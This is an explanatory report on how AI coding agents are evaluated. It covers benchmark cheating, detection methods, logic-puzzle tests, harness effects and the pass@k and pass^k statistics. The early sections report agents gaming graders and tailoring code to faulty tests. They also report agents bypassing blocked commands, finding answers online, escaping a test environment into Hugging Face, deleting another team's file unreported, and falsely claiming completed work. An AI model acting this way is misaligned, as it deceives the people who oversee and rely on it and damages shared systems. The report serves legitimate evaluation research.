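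Agents sometimes try to get around the restrictions on a test environment. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that when Qwen's developers blocked certain GitHub actions, agents tried other commands instead. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was being tested on and found the answers online. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, describes a more serious case from July 2026, in which a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

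The defences work best together. ExpertCrowd-SWE, for example, uses newly written, mostly unpublished tasks and gives the agent no network access. But none of these measures stops an agent from exploiting a weak grader.

### How evaluators count cheating

A cheating rate depends on what the evaluator counts as cheating and how many cases they catch. Evaluators usually have a language model read the logs. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for its cybersecurity tests, where the agent may attack only certain targets. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the model reading the logs may miss cases.

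Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, they did not consistently admit to them, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning did not reliably mention the cheating either.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a set of programming tasks that make cheating easy. Its authors compared human review with three ways of detecting cheating, which were a model judge, tests hidden from the agent, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the need for judgement by building shortcuts into command-line tasks so that software can detect their use. However, an agent may cheat in ways that don't use those shortcuts.

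### Rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

The widest current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

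OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash most often, in 62.8%. InternetUA reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Rates can differ widely between models from the same company. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

Besides fooling a grader, Gray Swan's definition includes achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Such behaviour matters to anyone who gives an agent access to shared systems, even when it doesn't affect a benchmark score.

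The averages can hide a high rate of cheating in a single scenario. A model that cheated in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%. If a company's work resembles that scenario, 20% is the relevant figure. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private, which protects them from contamination but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how closely the tasks resemble their own work.

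### How the situation changes the rate

The same model can cheat rarely in one situation and almost always in another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. It could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or tailor its code to the faulty test. The instructions forbade tailoring, so passing that test was a sign of cheating.

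When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, and 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The increase came from one line telling the teams that any code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given this line, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

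When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating to 20% when the cheat had no label, but only to 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

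Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it was shown an accepted cheat. It is not immune, though, given its 4.1% result in Gray Swan's scenarios. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a test that honest code would fail, so the 94% does not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. But tests that reject correct work are common, and in a company's own repository the agent can usually read them. An organisation that runs several agents on shared files should therefore measure cheating in that setup, and remove rejected cheats from the files instead of just labelling them.

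### What to do with runs that cheated

METR runs each task six times. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the grade. METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows.

METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model it had tested in the same harness. How METR counted the cheating runs greatly changed its estimate of the model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts a 50% success rate. Counting those runs as failures, METR's standard practice, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval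 from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the long tasks then had no data.

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate a model's ability, since the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. But failure is the right grade for someone deciding whether to rely on the agent, because the agent did not do the work as instructed. A score should be published with the number of runs the evaluators flagged and the score under each way of counting them.

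### High scores on visible examples

An agent that can see examples of how its work will be graded may fit the work to those examples. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such work performs on other cases. In ten of its tasks, a coding agent had to build a complete agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs, from a written requirement. The coding agent could test its work on two visible cases, with scores and feedback on up to ten submissions. The researchers then froze the agent it had built and ran it on six cases that the coding agent had never seen.

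Five models each attempted the ten tasks, for a total of 50 runs. In 11 runs, the product's final score on the visible cases was at least 90 out of 100. These 11 products averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases.

The obvious explanation is overfitting, which means tailoring the work to the visible cases in ways that don't carry over to others. One of the 11 products, a tool that answers questions about databases, is a clear example. Qwen3.6 wrote a 2,073-line script that looked for phrases from the two visible requests and ran queries prepared for them. The script scored 96 on those two requests but crashed on all six unseen ones. Five of the crashes came within a hundredth of a second because the script did not recognise the type of request.

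But many products crashed for other reasons. Some could not read their input, and some tried to install software in a folder where the requirement forbade it. Among the products for which Wang and colleagues had execution records, 157 of 270 attempts at unseen cases (58%) failed basic validity checks and so scored zero. Of these, 139 ended with an error and 15 ran out of time. The published averages imply a mean score of about 27 out of 100 for the other 113 attempts. Crashes therefore account for much of the poor result, but the products also did badly when they ran.

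Overfitting does not account for all the low scores, even among working products. The unseen cases deliberately covered parts of the requirement that the visible cases left out, so a product could also lose points because the coding agent had not built those parts. The gap between 90 and 9.9 combines the effects of code tailored to the visible cases, crashes and unfinished work.

Five other tasks give a cleaner comparison because their visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. In these tasks, the coding agent had to improve an existing agent. The improved versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. Wang and colleagues found changes tailored to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs. Some of the 13.1-point gain was also luck, because the procedure kept whichever of up to five versions had scored best on a small number of visible cases.

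The coding agents' own reports did not reliably reveal such failures. Wang and colleagues compared 61 final reports from the building and improvement tasks with the records of the runs. The records contradicted 9 of the 40 reports that claimed the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Outside benchmarks, Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that the conversion was done.

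## What scores on logic puzzles and reasoning tests show

Faulty tests, remembered fixes and cheating all make it hard to tell how a coding agent got its score. Logic puzzles avoid many of these problems. A program generates them, so evaluators can set the difficulty and make new puzzles that no model saw in training. Each puzzle has an exact answer, so nobody has to decide whether an unexpected solution is good enough.

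### A small puzzle and a large one

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, generated 1,000 puzzles in which the solver works out who lives in which house. One has three houses in a row, occupied by Eric, Peter and Arnold. Each man has a different drink (milk, water or tea) and a different hobby (photography, cooking or gardening). There are six clues:

1. Arnold is not in the first house.
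2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in the first house.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker is not in the second house.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left (clue 4), which rules out the first house, and clue 6 rules out the second. Eric therefore lives in the third house and the cook in the second. Arnold can't live in the first house, so he lives in the second and drinks water, and Peter lives in the first and drinks tea. The photographer isn't in the first house and the cook is in the second, so Eric is the photographer and Peter is the gardener.

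With N houses and M attributes, there are (N!)^M ways to fill in the grid, which is 216 for three houses with three attributes and about 10^17 for six houses with six attributes. To make a puzzle, the program fills in a grid at random and lists all the clues that are true of it. It then removes clues one by one, as long as a solver confirms that only one solution remains. Larger puzzles often force the solver to assume something, run into a contradiction and go back.

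A model gets credit for a puzzle only if it fills in the whole grid correctly. In early 2025 OpenAI's o1 solved 81.0% of the puzzles, although it was the only model for which Lin and colleagues took the best of three runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36.2% overall but only 1.0% of the puzzles in the largest size group, so an overall score depends heavily on the mix of puzzle sizes.

*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports GPT-5's results by difficulty level, with five puzzles of each type at each level. On ten of the 21 types, GPT-5 solved all 50 trivial puzzles, 38 of the 50 easy ones, 33 of the normal ones and 4 of the hard ones. The four hard puzzles it solved were all sudokus, yet it failed all five easy sudokus. Puzzles that are easy for people may not be easy for a model, or the five failures may have had a cause unrelated to logic, such as the format of the answer.

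These limits change quickly. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) covers 51 models. Those released before late 2024 solved almost nothing, OpenAI's o3 reached 3.0% in early 2025, and scores rose sharply from about November 2025.

### Changing the names, the numbers or an irrelevant detail

Evaluators can also change a question's details but keep its logic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did this with 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They replaced the names and numbers in each question with blanks, then filled in the blanks 50 different ways to make 50 test sets of 100 questions.

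Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues took such differences as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance could also produce them. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each question, whatever the names and numbers, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 questions would typically differ by about 18 points.

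The comparison with the original questions is better evidence. Of 25 models, 21 did better on the originals than they typically did on the variants, which suggests that some had seen the originals in training. However, all the models answered the same 100 originals, so the 21 results are not independent. GPT-4o did only negligibly worse on the variants.

In another test, the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. Providing eight worked examples of the same question without the extra clause did not restore it.

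Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning logically. A milder explanation is that nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a model may learn to use them all. That habit would still be a problem in coding, because bug reports contain many irrelevant details.

These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of their score drops doesn't show how much current models would drop. But the templates are public, so anyone can generate new variants and test the model they intend to use.

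### Errors on easy questions

When a model scores 95% on a set of easy questions, people often blame the other 5% on mistakes in the benchmark. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked 15 older benchmarks for such mistakes. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected every question that any model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the benchmarks and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

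Models can score too low on reasoning tests because the tests contain errors. One question in SVAMP, an arithmetic benchmark, mentions 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags there are, but the recorded answer was 2. When Vendrow and colleagues removed 27 questions from a sample of 300 SVAMP questions and corrected 3 others, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3. About three quarters of the apparent errors therefore came from flaws in the benchmark, and the rest were the models' own. Even o1 at high effort, the best model overall, got 2 of 274 cleaned questions wrong on GSM8K, another math benchmark, and 5 of 195 questions about what a word such as "it" refers to.

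Some of the remaining errors followed a pattern. When asked how many six-seat buses would carry 67 classes of 66 students, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated 737, then rounded up to 738 on the grounds that a bus can't be divided. It made this mistake on 20% of similar questions whose answer was a prime number. An average score of 99% can hide such a weakness, which matters a lot to someone whose work involves that kind of calculation.

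The cleaning can miss a bad question if every model gives the recorded answer. The models were current in January 2025, so their mistakes are dated, but the method works for any set of easy tasks that a company expects an agent to get right every time.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), the best-known puzzle-based argument against language models. The team tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on increasingly large versions of four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

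The procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi is simple. To move n disks, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. This takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

Many readers took the results as proof that the models do not reason. That argument has four parts:

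1. Accuracy collapses to about zero once a puzzle passes a certain size.
2. The test does not cause the collapse, because the puzzles have solutions and the models have room to write them out.
3. A model that could reason would apply the procedure that works on small puzzles to larger ones.
4. Therefore the models do not reason.

Shojaee and colleagues' own conclusion was narrower: the models lacked reasoning abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

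*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens. At that rate, a solution for 13 disks would need about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models were allowed. But accuracy collapsed at seven or eight disks, and a solution for eight needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen's explanation was that the models stopped early by choice, and one had written that it would stop to keep its answer short.

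In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle came at around move 40. Stopping early would leave the list of moves unfinished, but it would not explain a wrong move. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether output limits were to blame by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still had trouble at around eight disks, so output limits cannot be the whole explanation.

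Critics were right that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. If the boat holds three, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues originally counted these cases as failures. They later dropped them and pointed out that the models mostly failed from three pairs up, although the three-pair puzzle takes just 11 moves.

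Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases of the river-crossing puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat that held four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat that held three. The 100-pair puzzle is easier because the bigger boat allows many more solutions, so the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues fairly objected that such programs are probably in the training data, so a model can recall one without understanding it. But in their own experiments, models given the procedure in the prompt still failed at about the same puzzle size. At least part of the difficulty was therefore in carrying out a long series of steps. This weakens the case that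 the models can't reason, because people who understand a method also make mistakes when they apply it hundreds of times. With a 1% chance of error per move, the chance of getting 255 moves right is 8%.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. It describes a version of the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks and shuffled labels, so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy still collapsed as the list of moves grew, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. But a constant error rate can't fully explain the failures, because in Apple's tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

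Newer models get further before they fail. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), most models collapsed at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, but Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 did not. Every model failed the fifth level of a puzzle about measuring out water with jugs.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) reports the most useful later experiment for anyone choosing a coding agent. The researchers hid a rule made up of many small logical terms. They gave the model the terms found so far and 32 rows of data, and it had to work out the next term. Each additional known term adds calculation, because the model must cancel its effect on the data, but the method stays the same. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

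| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts with code ended in server errors. Koplow and colleagues tested whether the models needed to run the code or only to write it. They let two small Qwen models solve one step with code, then turned execution off. The models still had the working program in their context, but their accuracy on the next step was at most 0.4%.

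The collapse is real for models that work without tools, but it doesn't show that they cannot reason. A coding agent has a shell and can write a program to do any long, exact calculation. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) reports that even gpt-oss-20b, a small model, solved 84.75% of a set of extra-large zebra puzzles by translating them for an exact solver. The older results are still a reason for caution about long tasks that an agent does step by step without writing a program, such as making the same edit in 200 files.

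### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small two-dimensional games. The agent isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that fixed sets of puzzles lose their value as developers train on similar data, and that interactive games test more directly whether a system can adapt to something new.

Frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, attributes the 100% score to the adapted setup. In September the gap was larger for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% with the standard setup (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*) and 99.9% with OpenAI's (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*).

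The harness matters here because an agent that has worked out what a button does must still have that information 50 moves later. The standard harness lets a model save notes for later turns. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an alternative for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting keeps the model's reasoning from previous turns, and the other, called compaction, condenses the context as it fills up. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got beyond the first.

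Constantin's headline overstates the harness's effect, since scores on the standard setup also rose enormously between March and November. Scores from a common harness are better for comparing models, while the adapted harness's score is more useful to someone who will run GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's settings. A company that builds its own harness can't count on either figure, and may lose much of a model's ability if it discards the model's earlier reasoning.

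### What puzzle scores predict about long practical tasks

Puzzle scores help somewhat in ranking general-purpose models. Lin and colleagues found that their puzzle ranking agreed with rankings from a mathematics benchmark and from LiveCodeBench. But those benchmarks also consist of short, self-contained problems, and users cannot infer from similar rankings how often an agent will finish a day's work correctly.

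A high score on one type of puzzle can also reflect a narrow skill. The network in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) has roughly 800,000 parameters, about a thousandth as many as even a very small language model. After training on 1,000 sudokus, it solved 99.9% of a difficult test set, but it cannot read a bug report. Success on hard problems also doesn't guarantee success on problems that seem easier. GPT-5.6 Sol's low ARC-AGI-3 scores puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

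Most puzzles state all the rules at the start, and even ARC-AGI-3 signals when a level is complete. In practical work, the request may be incomplete, the agent must decide when it has finished, and a mistake may go unnoticed for weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expects many problems with open-ended tasks for similar reasons, and calls the robustness of the model's new abilities the key question. He wrote on the day of the model's release and had no measurements of such tasks. The puzzle results don't show whether he is right, so a buyer needs results from work that resembles their own.

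### Machine-checked proofs

A buyer doesn't need a model's track record when a program can verify each result completely. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem is true, even if the model found the proof by luck after many failed attempts.

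Formal proof checking makes an unreliable model far more useful. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attempted each of 100 mathematical questions 20 times. It answered 44 of them correctly at least once, but only 15% of its runs were correct, and more than three quarters of the answers it gave were wrong. A user with no way to check the answers could do little with them. If each answer came with a formal proof, the user could discard those the proof checker rejected and keep the correct answers to the 44 questions.

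Programmers can prove things about software in the same way, but they first need an exact statement of what the program must do. Most requests, like the one for Django's Paginator, don't include one. The kernel also cannot check whether the statement matches what its author wanted. Suppose a model proves that a sorting function always returns a list in the right order. A function that always returns an empty list meets that requirement too. The statement must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, and a person has to notice if that condition is missing.

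## How success is counted when the same task is run many times

In 2,000 runs on the 100 Leipzig mathematics questions, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 44 questions correctly at least once, but only 15% of its runs were correct. When each task is run more than once, the choice of how to summarise the results can change which of two agents looks better.

### pass@k and pass^k

Evaluators mostly use two measures for repeated runs. *pass@k* ("pass at k") is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k runs succeed. For a whole benchmark, they compute the measure for each task and then average over the tasks. When k is 1, both measures equal the ordinary average score. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level and pass^k falls or stays level, so either figure is hard to interpret without k.

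If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its runs are independent, pass^k is p^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. But nobody knows p. The evaluator has n runs, of which c succeeded, and estimates the two measures from those:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, and it is 0 if k is larger than n.

The formula for pass^k comes from counting the ways to pick k different runs out of the n. The runs in each pick are k independent attempts, so the chance that all of them succeeded is p^k. The share of picks that contain only successes is therefore p^k on average. With c successes, C(c, k) of the C(n, k) possible picks contain only successes, which gives the formula. For pass@k, the same argument applies to failures. The share of picks that contain only failures is C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), and every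 other pick contains at least one success.

Both estimators are unbiased, meaning they would average out to the true value if the evaluator repeated the whole experiment many times. They require independent runs. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) warn in *One Success Isn't Reliability* that the results become unreliable if two attempts share database rows or stored data, so their software resets everything before each attempt.

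Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs. To estimate pass@3 and pass^3, the evaluator considers the ten ways to pick three of those runs. Only one run failed, so every pick contains a success, and the estimate of pass@3 is 1.0. Four of the ten picks leave out the failed run, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.4.

Cubing the observed success rate of 0.8, which gives 0.512, can count one successful run as two or three successes. The calculation is the same as picking three times from the same five runs and putting each run back after picking it.

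Cubing the observed success rate overestimates pass^3 on average. Suppose the true success rate is 0.8, so the true pass^3 is 0.512, and each estimate uses five runs. The unbiased formula gives 1.0 for five successes, 0.4 for four, 0.1 for three and 0 for fewer. Weighted by how often they occur, these values average 0.512, while the cubed rates average 0.585. Chen and colleagues show that the corresponding shortcut for pass@k consistently gives too low a figure.

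With five runs, the estimate of pass^3 for a single task can only be 0, 0.1, 0.4 or 1. This scale is far too crude for judging one task, but the average over a large set of tasks can still be informative.

### Why the average does not determine reliability

Two agents with the same average success rate can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do in the first section. Pass@k and pass^k show the difference, here for two agents that both average 70%.

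| Agent | Average score | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task in 70% of runs | 70% | 99.8% | 17% |
| Always solves the same 70% of tasks | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Real agents differ in this way too. Li and colleagues tested models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, processing a refund or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted each task 20 times, and an attempt passed only if it made every required change to the company's records and no others.

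| Model | Average score | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are less than a point apart on average, but GPT-6 Astra completed more than twice as many tasks without failure. It also nearly matched Claude Opus 5 on pass^20, although its average was eight points lower. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but on more than three quarters of them it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

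These results also show that raising a benchmark's average score to the power k is a bad way to estimate pass^k. For Claude Opus 5, 0.665 to the power 20 is about 0.03%, but the measured pass^20 was 47.5%. The calculation would be right only if every task were equally hard for the agent.

Squaring an agent's average success rate gives the wrong pass^2 when its success rate differs between tasks. Suppose an agent always solves one task and solves another 40% of the time. Its average is 70%, and squaring that gives 49%. But its chance of solving the same task twice in a row is 100% for the first and 16% for the second, so pass^2, the average of those two chances, is 58%.

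The same thing happens with any number of tasks. If an agent has the same success rate on every task, pass^k equals the average rate raised to the power k. Raising the rate on one task and lowering it by the same amount on another leaves the average unchanged but increases pass^k. This is because p^k, where p is the success rate on a task, climbs more steeply as p increases, so the gain on the first task is larger than the loss on the second. Repeated changes like this, each pushing two tasks' rates further apart, can produce any set of unequal rates with the same average. Since every change raises pass^k, it is always higher than the average raised to the power k when success rates differ between tasks.

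Raising each task's observed success rate to the power k tends to overstate pass^k because there are too few runs, while raising the overall average success rate to the power k understates it because tasks differ in difficulty. Readers can avoid both errors if evaluators publish the number of successes for each task.

### The introduction of pass^k in 2024

pass@k is the older measure. Chen and colleagues took it from a 2019 paper by Kulal and others and gave it its unbiased estimator in 2021. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for customer service. They argued that pass@k suits programming because tests can pick out a correct program from many attempts. A customer service agent usually has one chance to help each customer, and it has to get the same kind of request right for a great many customers.

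In τ-bench, the agent talks to a customer played by another language model. It can look up and change records in a database, and it has to follow the company's written policy. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. The run passes if the agent's only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

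In τ-bench, the simulated customer has the same instructions in every run, but its wording varies. Yao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for the agent and 1 for the customer, so pass^k partly measures whether the agent can handle different conversations about the same request.

GPT-4o, the best model tested, solved 61.2% of the 115 retail tasks and 35.2% of the 50 airline tasks on average. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks, the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, was under 25%. That is poor for a system meant to serve the public, though much higher than the 2% expected if all the tasks had been equally hard.

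The airline result is less trustworthy. Rabanser and colleagues cite a later audit that found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, and they used only the other 26. Scores have also risen since 2024. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, reports that the best models later exceeded 80% on the retail tasks and that Anthropic began to discuss pass^k in the documents it publishes about its models.

### Tasks solved always, sometimes or never

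Evaluators can also sort tasks by whether the agent solved them in all, some or none of its runs. METR did this for GPT-5, a 2025 model with a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved about a third, and solved the rest in some runs but not others.

If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task, it would have succeeded in all six of METR's usual runs on fewer than 2% of tasks and failed in all six on fewer than 2%. A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length therefore doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on each one. Someone with a recurring task of this kind can learn a lot by having the model try it a few times.

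However, "always" and "never" describe only the runs that were made. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 53% chance of solving it every time in six runs. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, makes the same point about failures. A task that the agent solves 10% of the time has a 43% chance of remaining unsolved after eight runs.

In that study, the original agent tried each of 128 tasks eight times and failed 83 of them every time. Modified versions of the agent then solved 7 of the 83, in 10 of another 664 runs. Rerunning the original agent would also be expected to produce a few successes if it can occasionally solve some of these tasks, so the results don't show that the modifications made them solvable.

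Grading errors can distort these measures more than they distort the average. The grader from the earlier example rejects 10% of correct work and accepts 15% of incorrect work. If its errors are random, a perfect agent will have a pass^5 of only 59%, and an agent that never succeeds will have a pass@5 of 56%. In practice, many errors aren't random. An overly strict test may reject the same correct solution every time, making it look as if the agent can never do the task.

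### Which agent suits which user

Vrdoljak and colleagues also counted how often the two leading models on ExpertCrowd-SWE succeeded over their five runs at each of the 100 tasks. They counted a run as a success only if it received full credit.

| Model | Successful runs | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |

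Claude Opus 5.5 completed more of the tasks at least once in five runs, but GPT-6 Astra completed more of them in all five. The partial-credit scores show the same difference. Counting only the best run on each task would raise Claude Opus 5.5's score from 67.3% to 80.9%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 63.7% to 71.4%.

Vrdoljak and colleagues conclude that Claude Opus 5.5 is better for a user who can collect several attempts and check them, and that GPT-6 Astra is better for a user who needs a single attempt to be right, because it is more reliable. The advice about single attempts holds only if the user can find out beforehand which tasks GPT-6 Astra does reliably and give it only those. On a new task that neither model has tried, one run of Claude Opus 5.5 is, if anything, slightly more likely to succeed, because a higher share of its runs are successful.

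A company that needs the same kind of software update every week can have an agent try the task several times, then give it to the agent if every run succeeds and keep it with a programmer otherwise. In a trial of five runs, GPT-6 Astra would succeed every time on 15 of the 100 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. For a programmer with a difficult one-off bug and a good set of tests, the 47 tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 solved at least once are more relevant than the 9 it solved every time.

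*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) argues that users usually need an agent to succeed in a single run. A run may take dozens of tool calls and a lot of time, and it can leave changes that somebody has to undo, so engineers don't run a coding agent fifty times and choose the best result. This is a good reason not to advertise an agent with its pass@k, but it doesn't make pass^k the right measure for everyone. For a user who will run an unfamiliar task once, the relevant figure is the average success rate per run.

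Neither leading model is reliable on these tasks. On 80 of the 100, no model earned full credit in all five runs. The tasks were chosen to be hard, but gaps between pass@k and pass^k also appear on easier work. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 attempted 17 engineering simulation tasks five times each. Its pass^3 was 77.1%, although its pass@3 of 96.5% alone would make the tasks look nearly solved.

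An agent can get nearly the same benchmark score each time the test is repeated and still be unreliable on individual tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable overall score of the seven models in ExpertCrowd-SWE, yet its results on individual tasks varied the most from run to run. Of the 25 tasks it solved at least once in five runs, it solved only one every time. Its successes and failures fell on different tasks in each run and cancelled out in the average. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports the same effect in another set of tests. Repeating the runs hardly changed the average score, but of the 24 tasks solved at least once in five runs, only 12 were solved every time.

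### Outcome consistency

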